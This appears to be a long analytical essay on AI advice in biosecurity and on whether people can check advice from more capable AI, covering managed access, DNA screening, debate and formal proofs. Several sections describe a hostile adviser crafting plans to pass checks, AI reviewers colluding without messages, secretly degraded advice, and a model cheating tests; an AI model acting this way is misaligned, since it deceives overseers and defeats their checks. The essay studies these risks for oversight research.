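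Mattsson and colleagues also consider making the advice slightly inaccurate or adding some randomness to it. They point out that competition discourages this, since customers want good answers, and that deliberately underperforming could amount to manipulating the user. It would also make unchecked advice more dangerous, because a scientist may act on an answer that was secretly degraded, whereas after an open refusal she would know to look elsewhere.

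Developers can try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model, rather than stop the model from using it. They can leave certain material out of the training data, or use further training to suppress what the model has already learned. No clever wording can extract a fact that the model does not have, but a capable model may be able to infer some of the missing facts from other biology it knows, or find them with a search engine.

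*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) includes information removal among its priorities, along with filters for biological design tools, which produce genetic sequences or protein designs instead of text. The paper judges which safeguards deserve investment but does not measure how much either of these would reduce the risk. Researchers have also proposed sorting pathogen data into five levels, with tighter controls on the data most likely to give a model dangerous abilities. Most biological data would stay open, but scientists working on the worst diseases would again lose the most. A model that has learned less about how a virus changes may be worse at helping them prepare for new variants.

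When anyone can download a model, users can remove its safeguards. In an interview with RAND, Steph Guerra calls these open models a central part of the AI ecosystem, because they support open research and let organisations run AI without depending on another company. But they limit what a commercial chatbot can achieve by refusing, since a refusal mainly withholds knowledge that open models don't yet have. Guerra's team tested several open models and found them quite comparable to the frontier ones, so there may not be much of that knowledge.

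### Finding out who is asking

If the adviser can identify the defender, the theorem no longer applies, and the AI can give her its best advice in private. Managed access tries to do this by reserving sensitive capabilities for people whose identity and purpose somebody has checked. Mattsson and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic already do this to some extent when they first release a frontier model only to approved organisations.

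They also suggest that the AI could do some of the vetting itself, for example by asking the worried employee what the coworker has said and how it felt. A real target could answer more easily than a bully, but a bully could invent an answer, and an attacker could behave well through several conversations to earn trust. These checks work only if honesty is easier to demonstrate than to fake. Anyone can type a claim into a chat, whereas it takes years to acquire a record of published research and an employer who will vouch for it.

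Imperfect vetting can still be useful. In the treasure game, let x be the chance that the attacker gets past the vetting and reads the private advice. The defender then gets 1/2 with probability x and 3/4 otherwise, which averages 3/4 − x/4. If one attacker in five gets through, she still expects 0.70, which keeps most of the benefit of perfect secrecy. The same failure rate would be intolerable if the advice were a recipe for ruin, because one person who got through could be enough to cause that ruin.

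Guerra offers human genome data as a precedent. Scientists can access it for legitimate research under controls that protect privacy and security, but it is not available to everyone. This is encouraging evidence that researchers can work under such a system, but weaker evidence that the system would stop a determined attacker, because leaked genome data does less harm and attackers have less reason to spend years gaining access to it. A committee can also examine a dataset's fixed contents beforehand, whereas nobody can list every question an adviser might be able to answer.

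Checking credentials establishes who someone is more reliably than what they intend. The scientists whose accounts Anthropic banned in 2026 had real scientific jobs, but the company still could not say what they intended. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who would presumably have passed most vetting. Managed access therefore protects better against the untrained loner whom Amodei fears than against a malicious expert.

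Honest scientists would have to fill in applications, wait for decisions and perhaps let the company monitor their questions. Mattsson and colleagues note the conflict between safety and privacy, and the risk that powerful tools will go mainly to people who are already well placed. A large university can employ someone to deal with the paperwork, but an independent researcher, or a small hospital in a poor country facing an outbreak, may find it harder to prove who they are, though their need may be greater. Guerra wants scientists to help design the rules, and says the aim is to define precisely who is legitimate and give those people the most powerful tools.

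### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

An attacker who gets a complete answer from the AI still has to build the weapon. Many biologists order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, so those companies may be able to stop an attack even when every safeguard on the AI has failed.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack describes how his company and others screen orders. They compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If a sequence looks dangerous, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make it. Screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a sale. A company that skips it may win the business, so Gammack wants the law to require every company to screen.

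The United States took a step in that direction on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists who receive federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders above a short minimum length, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA, which may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. It takes full effect in October 2027.

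It improves on the 2024 framework mainly in enforcement. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test suppliers and screening systems, where previously companies mostly vouched for themselves. A researcher who breaks the rules could lose funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in the journal *Science*.

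However, the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers with both covered and uncovered customers may decide to screen everybody, but those that sell only to privately funded customers have little reason to pay for screening. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* that the policy would make misuse harder, though he thinks some key terms are vague and a determined buyer could get round it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it does not address other ways of making dangerous organisms. Endy also doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly.

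Two bills in Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the United States. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own measures.

AI may make the screening harder. Screening that looks for resemblance to known threats can miss a sequence that does the same harm but looks different, and AI tools are getting better at designing unfamiliar sequences. An earlier federal standard was due to change on 13 October 2026 from judging sequences by resemblance to judging them by function. Less than two weeks before, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, complained that the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to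 do this. Under the November policy, NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them.

DNA screening probably hinders honest customers less than filters on an adviser do, because a supplier can investigate a suspicious order before rejecting it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, sets goals for 2030 that include keeping genetic material cheap and easy for legitimate customers to obtain. Other goals are for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if suppliers meet these goals, some may not screen at all, so a further goal is to prevent attackers from finding out which ones.

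### Putting the layers together

Since attackers can get past any one of these barriers, RAND recommends combining them. Its strategy, published in August (RAND, 2026), contains nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands the screening of customers and biological materials. Two would detect misuse by monitoring the use of AI models in real time and sharing warnings among companies and governments. The last three aim to deter attacks through early warning, tracing an attack to its source and responding quickly to outbreaks. The strategy is meant for extreme cases, which RAND's podcast describes as events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. That pandemic killed a confirmed seven million people.

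The measures work against different attackers. A person with little money or training might give up if he cannot get the information or materials. A state could probably get both, but it might hold back if it expected investigators to identify it, or expected vaccines and treatments to limit the damage. A group such as Aum Shinrikyo fits neither case. It had resources and an apocalyptic aim, so access controls and the threat of being caught might not have stopped it.

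Detection offers more hope against such a group. An attacker might consult several AI models and approach several suppliers, and look harmless to each. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* reports RAND's view that these signals could form a recognisable pattern if combined, which would take a shared system that no single company or agency can provide. Such a system would also collect a lot of information about innocent scientists, who often use several models and suppliers too. RAND has not yet shown that analysts could pick out the rare attacker without raising many false alarms.

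The strategy would have other drawbacks for researchers. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) points out that RAND wants to protect some of the same tools and datasets that are contributing to exciting medical advances. Several measures would lose their effectiveness if the United States acted alone, and some would take years to build. Harvard's Belfer Center considers the governance of frontier AI too dependent on companies' voluntary restraint, although it also says that the need for laboratories, equipment and trained people still hinders attackers.

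### Giving defenders better advice

A government can also use AI to strengthen the defender. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit, will first work on detecting new biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the government's description, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. OpenAI will give the lab "trusted access" to its most capable relevant models through a programme called Rosalind Biodefense, and Anthropic has promised similar access. In the terms of the treasure game, the lab's scientists will get private advice.

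The lab has less money to spend than its headline budget, because the companies are contributing mainly computing, credits for their own models, access and technical support, none of which can pay for a clinical trial. The government's share could pay for more of the physical work, and Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports another £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. Details of how the lab will operate are not yet public.

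Vaccines and treatments are a promising use of private advice, because the finished product can protect people even after everyone knows about it. An attacker might learn which diseases the public could now resist and choose another, but he could not take the protection away. However, if an AI far more capable than the lab's scientists designs a vaccine, the scientists will still have to decide whether it is safe to give to anyone.

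## The case that advice from a superior intelligence cannot be checked

The scientists can judge the vaccine only by what they know, and the AI may have designed it using things they don't know. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that people in this position cannot tell good advice from fatal advice. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* gives dozens of reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone, and several of them concern plans that an AI proposes and people approve. Together they make roughly this argument:

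1. Advice powerful enough to be decisive relies on facts about the world that people lack.
2. Whether a plan is safe depends on all its consequences, which people cannot work out without those facts.
3. So no advice is both decisive and checkable by humans.

Yudkowsky calls a plan decisive if it would stop everybody else from building a dangerous AI. Nobody can do that today, so he infers that any plan that would work must use something people haven't discovered. He compares people shown such a plan to someone in the thirteenth century who sees an accurate design for an air conditioner. That person could study every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine depends on laws of physics that nobody knew then.

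In another of his examples, a person assembles a biological design for an AI without knowing what it does. He could confirm that he had followed every instruction correctly and still have built a weapon, because the danger is in the design. The research group would do better, because it would ask what its treatment was for and test it. But it would be no safer than he was if its tests missed the effect that mattered.

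### How a strategic adviser gets past a good check

The argument so far applies even to an honest adviser, who could also overlook a consequence. But a check is much less useful when the adviser is hostile.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 plans are harmful by accident, and a checker approves every safe plan and catches 95 per cent of harmful ones. The checker stops 95 harmful plans and approves the other 5, along with the 900 safe plans. So 5 of the 905 approved plans are harmful, or about 0.55 per cent, compared with 10 per cent before the check.

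Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but 100 of the 1,000 plans come from hostile advisers, which submit only harmful plans that they know will pass. The checker approves all 1,000, so 10 per cent of the approved plans are harmful, the same share as before the check. The checker would still catch 95 per cent of accidental dangers, but none of these plans is dangerous by accident.

A hostile adviser could find such a plan by writing many drafts and discarding those it expected to fail. It would have to predict the checker's verdict, so keeping some of the tests secret helps. If only half of the hostile plans got through, 5.3 per cent of the approved plans would be harmful (50 out of 950). However, secrecy can't help if none of the tests would detect the danger.

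The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives the example of a manager who reviews an employee's computer code. The review might catch every innocent mistake but miss a fault the employee had deliberately hidden. It could still be adequate if the manager had good reason to think the employee honest. Similarly, a detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi because the suspect seems unable to have invented it. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence from a superintelligence, which could easily invent it. A checker therefore needs evidence about the adviser, such as its track record, as well as about the advice.

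Training can make an AI's advice harder to check even if the AI has no hostile aim. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that training an AI to win human approval concentrates its remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. The errors may also be unlike human ones, so a reviewer may not know to look for them. The paper is about AI systems that do research on making AI safe, but its argument also applies to other advice that people find hard to judge.

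How much this matters depends on what the AI learns. In the example above, it might learn to write safe plans in place of the 95 that the checker would reject, leaving only 5 harmful plans in 1,000. Or it might learn to make those 95 look safe, in which case 100 would still be harmful. The checker would approve every plan in both cases, so no one could tell from the approval rate which had happened.

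### Whether checking is easier than finding

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputes Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't verify an AI's proposals. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he says the claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field of research and development. If he is right, people may be able to check a plan without the knowledge that went into it. Sometimes people can't find an answer only because there are too many possibilities to search. Someone can know all the arithmetic needed to factor 8,051, for example, and still not find the factors.

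Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives an example from computing. Anyone who can program can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. But no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. A commenter replies that the checker need not judge every program. The checker can reject one that is too hard to assess and wait for a simpler one.

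This is a good rule for anyone who takes advice, and it weakens Yudkowsky's conclusion, because people need to recognise only some of the safe plans. But the checker will reject good plans that nobody can understand, and if Yudkowsky's first premise is right, those include all the decisive ones. The rule also doesn't protect against a plan that the checker wrongly thinks she understands.

John Wentworth, who also works on alignment, thinks mistakes of that second kind are normal. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he expects that if he thoroughly researched almost any product in his house, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, he would find faults that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them when he bought the product, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix them. He expects that people who delegate safety research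 to AI will likewise get work that is bad in ways they don't notice.

Commenters on the essay object that a buyer has to make a good choice in limited time, not a perfect one, and that people gain a great deal by relying on work they could not have done themselves. One adds that when he looks into popular products, he mostly finds clever features he hadn't appreciated. Wentworth's examples show that people miss many small faults, but the examples are weaker evidence that people would miss a disastrous one, because buyers complain about disasters and manufacturers can lose a lot of money over them.

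Wentworth and Christiano are also partly making different claims. A bridge design may be much easier to check than to produce but still too hard for most people to check. A narrower version of the pessimistic view, raised in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, is that a single property people can't verify is enough to cause trouble if their survival depends on it. For example, they might correctly verify that a vaccine is pure, stable and effective but be unable to check that it is safe in the long run.

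Christiano's evidence comes from fields where most people were trying to make things that worked. It is good evidence about honest advisers but much weaker evidence about hostile ones, which would look for plans whose faults were unusually hard to find.

### Whether a second system would catch the error

The research group could ask several AI systems about the same treatment. If the systems' errors were independent, a few systems could provide a very strong check. Two systems that each missed 5 per cent of dangers would both miss only 0.25 per cent. But if the second missed half of the dangers the first missed, they would both miss 2.5 per cent, ten times as many.

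Existing systems' errors are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. In a second collection, covering 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so shared errors may become a bigger problem as AI improves.

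Agreement between two systems is still some evidence that an answer is right. Suppose each is right on 80 out of 100 questions. If their errors were independent and they picked wrong options at random, about 2 per cent of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. If they were both wrong on 12 of the questions and chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, about 9 per cent would be. That is lower than the 20 per cent error rate of one system alone, but more than four times what someone who assumed independence would expect.

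Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 is perfect correlation. The typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The paper calls the three models, in effect, "a single oracle with noise". Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but this affects human forecasters too.

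Using a different kind of AI may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and a separate class of AI judges make correlated errors when grading work against written criteria. Its data can't show how much of the correlation comes from shared training and how much from other causes, such as disagreement among the human raters who set the standard.

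Comparing answers is also of limited use when a question has many good answers. Two honest advisers might design different treatments, and the difference would not show that either treatment was dangerous. The group would do better to ask the second system to look for faults in the first one's design. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this kind of review on 30 AI-written items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the items, each in a new session, found 42.7 per cent of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a different model raised the figure to 56.7 per cent.

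That is a useful improvement, but the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model was no better than the original. The experiment was small, and even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors, even though no one had designed them to deceive these particular reviewers.

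A weaker reviewer may also reject advice because it is better than the reviewer's own. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others by comparing their answers with its own, it overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. It marked errors it shared as correct, and marked correct answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong.

AI reviewers might also collude. Yudkowsky argues that if a hostile AI had to check another hostile AI's design, it might approve the design in return for a share of the benefits. He thinks systems that were intelligent enough could make this bargain without exchanging messages, by each working out how the other would behave. Copies of one system wouldn't need a bargain, since they would probably want the same thing.

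If one adviser in ten were hostile, two unrelated advisers would both be hostile one time in a hundred. Two copies of the same adviser would both be hostile one time in ten, so the second copy would add no protection. Systems from different companies fall between these cases, because the companies use similar data and training methods.

To collude without exchanging messages, two AI systems must each recognise the other's intentions and expect the other to cooperate, which takes more than a shared fault. Kraus (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. One honest AI reviewer could expose a plot if it were able to find the fault and people listened to it. In current systems, shared errors are better documented than collusion.

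### Whether a less ambitious answer would do

People could also avoid the first premise by asking for less. A research group might choose a vaccine that works in a familiar way and protects 70 per cent of people over one that is supposed to protect 99 per cent for reasons nobody understands. The familiar vaccine would have fewer unexplained parts in which to hide a flaw.

Yudkowsky answers that modest advice would not stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI. He observes that a sponge is perfectly safe, but making one would not stop them either. Christiano disagrees that any single act has to be decisive. He thinks AI could greatly reduce the danger through smaller contributions, such as advancing safety research and demonstrating the risks convincingly.

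In their book and its online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to discover useful safety techniques by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell which of its proposals were right. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system capable enough to have useful ideas and safe enough to consult. Neither side can yet prove its case, because the systems they disagree about don't exist.

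Medicine doesn't depend on settling that disagreement, because a treatment for one disease can be worth having even if it does nothing to prevent an AI catastrophe. The first premise therefore doesn't apply to everything a doctor might want to ask. However, many modest answers can add up to something nobody has checked as a whole. Wentworth imagines an expensive product that fails if any one of 100 workers makes a mistake. Even after it fails, a worker might not be able to tell whether his part was to blame.

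### Which questions people can check

How well people can check an answer depends on the kind of question. Carlsmith separates research that people can test by measurement, experiment or mathematics from research that they can assess only by thinking and arguing about it. For advice, it also matters whether the results arrive before or after the decision.

| What settles the question | Example | Does the answer rely on facts people lack? | Does checking it require foreseeing all its consequences? |
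|---|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Does a program always give the result its specification requires? | Perhaps, but the proof must state its assumptions | No |
| A quick experiment | Does a drug lower blood pressure within a week? | Perhaps | Not for the effect measured, but yes for overall safety |
| A slow or irreversible outcome | Does a treatment cause harm after twenty years? | Often | Yes, if people must decide before the outcome is known |
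| A judgement of value | Who should receive a scarce treatment first? | Sometimes, but more facts may not settle it | Partly, and people must also decide which consequences matter |

If a reliable program can check every step of a formal proof, it doesn't matter how clever or dishonest the proof's author is. An ordinary written proof offers less protection, and Bowkis and colleagues mention that current models sometimes produce compelling but false ones. Even a perfect proof establishes only the statement it proves. A proof that software always delivers the dose a doctor enters would not show that the dose was safe. Wentworth points out that describing exactly what a program should do can take as much work as writing it.

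Quick experiments can largely replace understanding. Yudkowsky's medieval observer couldn't predict that the air conditioner would produce cold air, but could switch it on and feel the result. AI research can sometimes use the same kind of check. Anthropic studied ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, and gave each one a target model and a scoring metric so researchers could measure whether a proposed fix worked.

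An experiment provides little evidence about effects that nobody measures. Chlorofluorocarbons, used in many refrigerators and air conditioners from around 1930, cooled very well, but chemists didn't warn until 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. An AI can also learn to satisfy a test without doing the task. Bowkis and colleagues cite results in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time on impossible coding tasks. A good score is therefore much stronger evidence if the adviser can't influence the measurement.

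Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for slow or irreversible outcomes. A two-year trial can't directly reveal a harm that starts in the fifth year, however many people take part. Bowkis and colleagues observe that science usually recovers from bad judgement because later results expose the mistake, but that it can't recover this way when the first serious mistake is a catastrophe. They are thinking of a company that wrongly concludes its next AI is safe and releases it. Christiano agrees that people would have to get that decision right the first time, but thinks they can learn a lot beforehand from experiments on weaker systems.

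Such evidence is easy to overrate. Ten studies may all suggest that an AI is safe, yet they could all be wrong for the same reason if they rely on one mistaken theory of how the AI behaves. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods for dividing a hard question into easier ones, including debate between AI systems, don't yet deal well with this kind of shared uncertainty.

Missing facts are often not the main obstacle to checking judgements of value. Wentworth says he couldn't check a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator was best for him, because he doesn't understand his own long-term values well enough to know whether the proof described them correctly. He would have the same problem if a human salesman gave him the proof. A more intelligent adviser might make the problem worse by being more persuasive, but Yudkowsky's two premises don't explain why it exists.

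The argument is too strong, because people can often check a plan they can't foresee by trying it on a small scale. A health service could give a new vaccine to a hundred volunteers, then to ten thousand people, and wait several years before offering it to everyone. This would limit the damage from an unexpected harm, even if nobody understood the vaccine's design.

It would give much less protection against a design that spread by itself, or one whose harm began only after most people had received it. A strategic adviser would have reason to propose such a design. Waiting could also do great harm in an epidemic, because people the vaccine might have saved would die during the trial.

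## Methods for checking an answer one could not have produced

Trials are slow because checkers have to wait for a treatment's effects to appear. Researchers in scalable oversight, the study of how weaker checkers can supervise more capable systems, look for quicker checks that work on the answer itself. They hope to rely on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. They make the adviser present its answer in a form that makes false steps easy to expose, rather than expecting the checker to judge a finished answer unaided.

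### Proofs that a small program can check

The strictest such form is a formal proof. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if fixed rules derive it from definitions, axioms or earlier results. To prove that two even numbers add up to an even number, for example, an author can write them as 2m and 2n and rewrite their sum as 2(m + n). The kernel confirms that the rules of arithmetic allow this and that the result fits the definition of an even number. It would reject the proof if the author rewrote the sum as 2mn instead.

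The kernel can check each step of a proof without having to find the proof or follow its strategy. To get a false step accepted, a hostile AI would have to exploit a bug in the kernel. Because the kernel is small, programmers can inspect it closely, or write a second one independently and run the proof through both. An author might also slip in an extra assumption, but Lean can list every axiom that a proof uses.

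Even an enormous proof can be checked this way. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with a great deal of help from Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, which took computers hours to check. A day later, two organisations that develop Lean and its main library of mathematics declared "full confidence" in it. Nobody has to read the whole proof to share that confidence, because the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, and mathematicians can read those.

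People do have to read the formal statements, because a proof assistant's kernel cannot check whether a statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a company wants to prove that its infusion pump never gives an overdose, but mistakenly writes a statement that covers only doses that are both above 10 milligrams and below 5. No such dose exists, so the statement is true, and the kernel would accept a proof of it, even if the pump were lethal.

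Experts can disagree about whether a proof establishes the right statement. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists compared the roughly one million lines of Lean code with the problem and said they were satisfied. They also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page written proof. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that OpenAI proved only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. Running the code again would not settle this dispute, because both sides can accept that the code is valid.

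The formal proof may also differ from the one that people read. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as a 166-page paper with Lean code. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's paper in places claims stronger results than the code proves. For example, the code requires stricter conditions for an estimate in Lemma 8.6 than the paper does. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice the mismatch, and OpenAI has confirmed it.

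The mismatch probably does not invalidate the result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who used an estimate from the paper, trusting that Lean had verified it, might be using something nobody had checked. *Unit* (2026) proposes a proof checker that would help people compare the two versions piece by piece. It does not claim to decide automatically whether they match, and it repeats the argument by Hansen's team that no computation can guarantee this in general.

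It is also unclear how much the solution settles. IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Scientific American*, explains that the proof relies on an outside force acting on the fluid. The official wording of the problem allows this, but mathematicians are more interested in what happens without such a force.

### What became of the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a much larger batch of results, only some of which had been formally checked. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a formal proof. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress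 in mathematics* promises more Lean proofs as the company obtains them, and says the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected two that depended on it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. The company also revised 14 others, some of which had faulty proofs or misstated results. Those 17 manuscripts are about 2.4 per cent of the batch, but the true error rate may be much higher because specialists had hardly begun to read the rest. The blogger thezvi (2026) says in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three withdrawn papers all came from the part without Lean proofs, as one would expect if formal checking works.

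Reports differ on who caught the mistake. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The Infobae article also quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the proofs that have not been formalised, which are the majority.

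Human confirmation has been much slower than rejection. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his field, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. He said acceptance would take time, and other mathematicians told *Scientific American* that it would take years to digest the whole batch. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have published the Lean-verified manuscripts first, which would have let readers focus on what the results mean before looking for mistakes in the rest.

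A proof can be verified before people understand it. The batch includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof has a Lean certificate, but that a day after publication almost no human had understood any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, has worked towards the conjecture for as long as he has known her, and she said the paper read as if someone on psychedelics had written it. If the formal statement correctly expresses the conjecture, she can rely on the theorem today, but she would have a harder time using the proof's ideas to prove something else.

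Asking another AI is a poor substitute for a formal check. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, called one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". A reader who can't follow the proof can't tell whether the older model found an error or rejected a correct proof.

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) notes that engineers already use formal proofs to verify critical software and hardware. It proposes linking proof checkers to programs that calculate mathematical answers, partly because a larger AI might exploit flaws in those programs to mislead its user. The research group could use a proof to check that the software analysing its trial works as intended. But the group has no formal definition of a safe treatment, and no axioms from which to derive how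 a patient's liver will respond.

### Debate between two advisers

Debate is meant for questions like these, where somebody has to use judgement. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, and each is rewarded for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Suppose the group has 1,024 patient files and wants to know how many of the patients suffered liver damage. A doctor can judge any one file but doesn't have time to read them all. The debate could go like this:

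1. The first adviser says the answer is 7, and the second says that is wrong.
2. The first adviser divides the files into two halves and says how many cases are in each. It says 4 and 3.
3. The second adviser chooses the half it thinks has been miscounted, and the first divides that half in the same way.
4. After ten divisions only one file is left. The doctor reads it and sees whether the first adviser described it correctly.

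If there are actually 8 cases, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, because correct counts would add up to 8. The same is true at every later division, so a second adviser who knows the files can trace the error to a single patient. If there are 7 cases and the first adviser counts honestly, the second has no error to trace, and the last file will confirm the first adviser's count. Either way, the doctor gets the right answer by reading one file.

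Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) and worked out which problems it could let a judge settle. They assumed a judge who works in *polynomial time*, meaning that the amount of work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Given a written argument from a single adviser, such a judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If two advisers argue perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

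The difference comes from having an opponent. An answer to a question q wins the debate if

there is a statement x₁ such that for every reply x₂ there is a statement x₃ ... such that the judge accepts (q, x₁, x₂, x₃, ..., xₙ)

Chess works the same way. Nobody could read through every line of play to check that a position is winning. But if a player claims to have a winning strategy, an opponent can challenge them to play it out, and a spectator only needs to recognise the checkmate at the end.

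This result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes about the final statement. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that the two AI systems must also have equal abilities and the right incentives, and that one must be truthful. According to the 2018 paper, the result also depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Two advisers who share a false belief would not challenge it, and systems trained on similar data share many errors. In the example, if neither adviser recognised an unusual kind of liver damage, the doctor would never open the file that showed it.

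### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even a truthful and capable opponent can lose to a dishonest adviser. In 2020 Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, described *obfuscated arguments*, in which the adviser makes a long argument that must contain a mistake somewhere, but neither side can find it.

Suppose the first adviser claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains one. The second adviser knows the claim is false, because quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. But if the number is the product of two huge primes, no known method on an ordinary computer could find them in a reasonable time, so the second adviser can't tell which range to challenge. It has to guess each time the first adviser divides a range, and will almost certainly end up challenging a range that contains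 no factor. The first adviser can make this argument without knowing where the factors are. Here the judge could run the quick test himself, but there may be no such test for a long argument about the safety of a drug.

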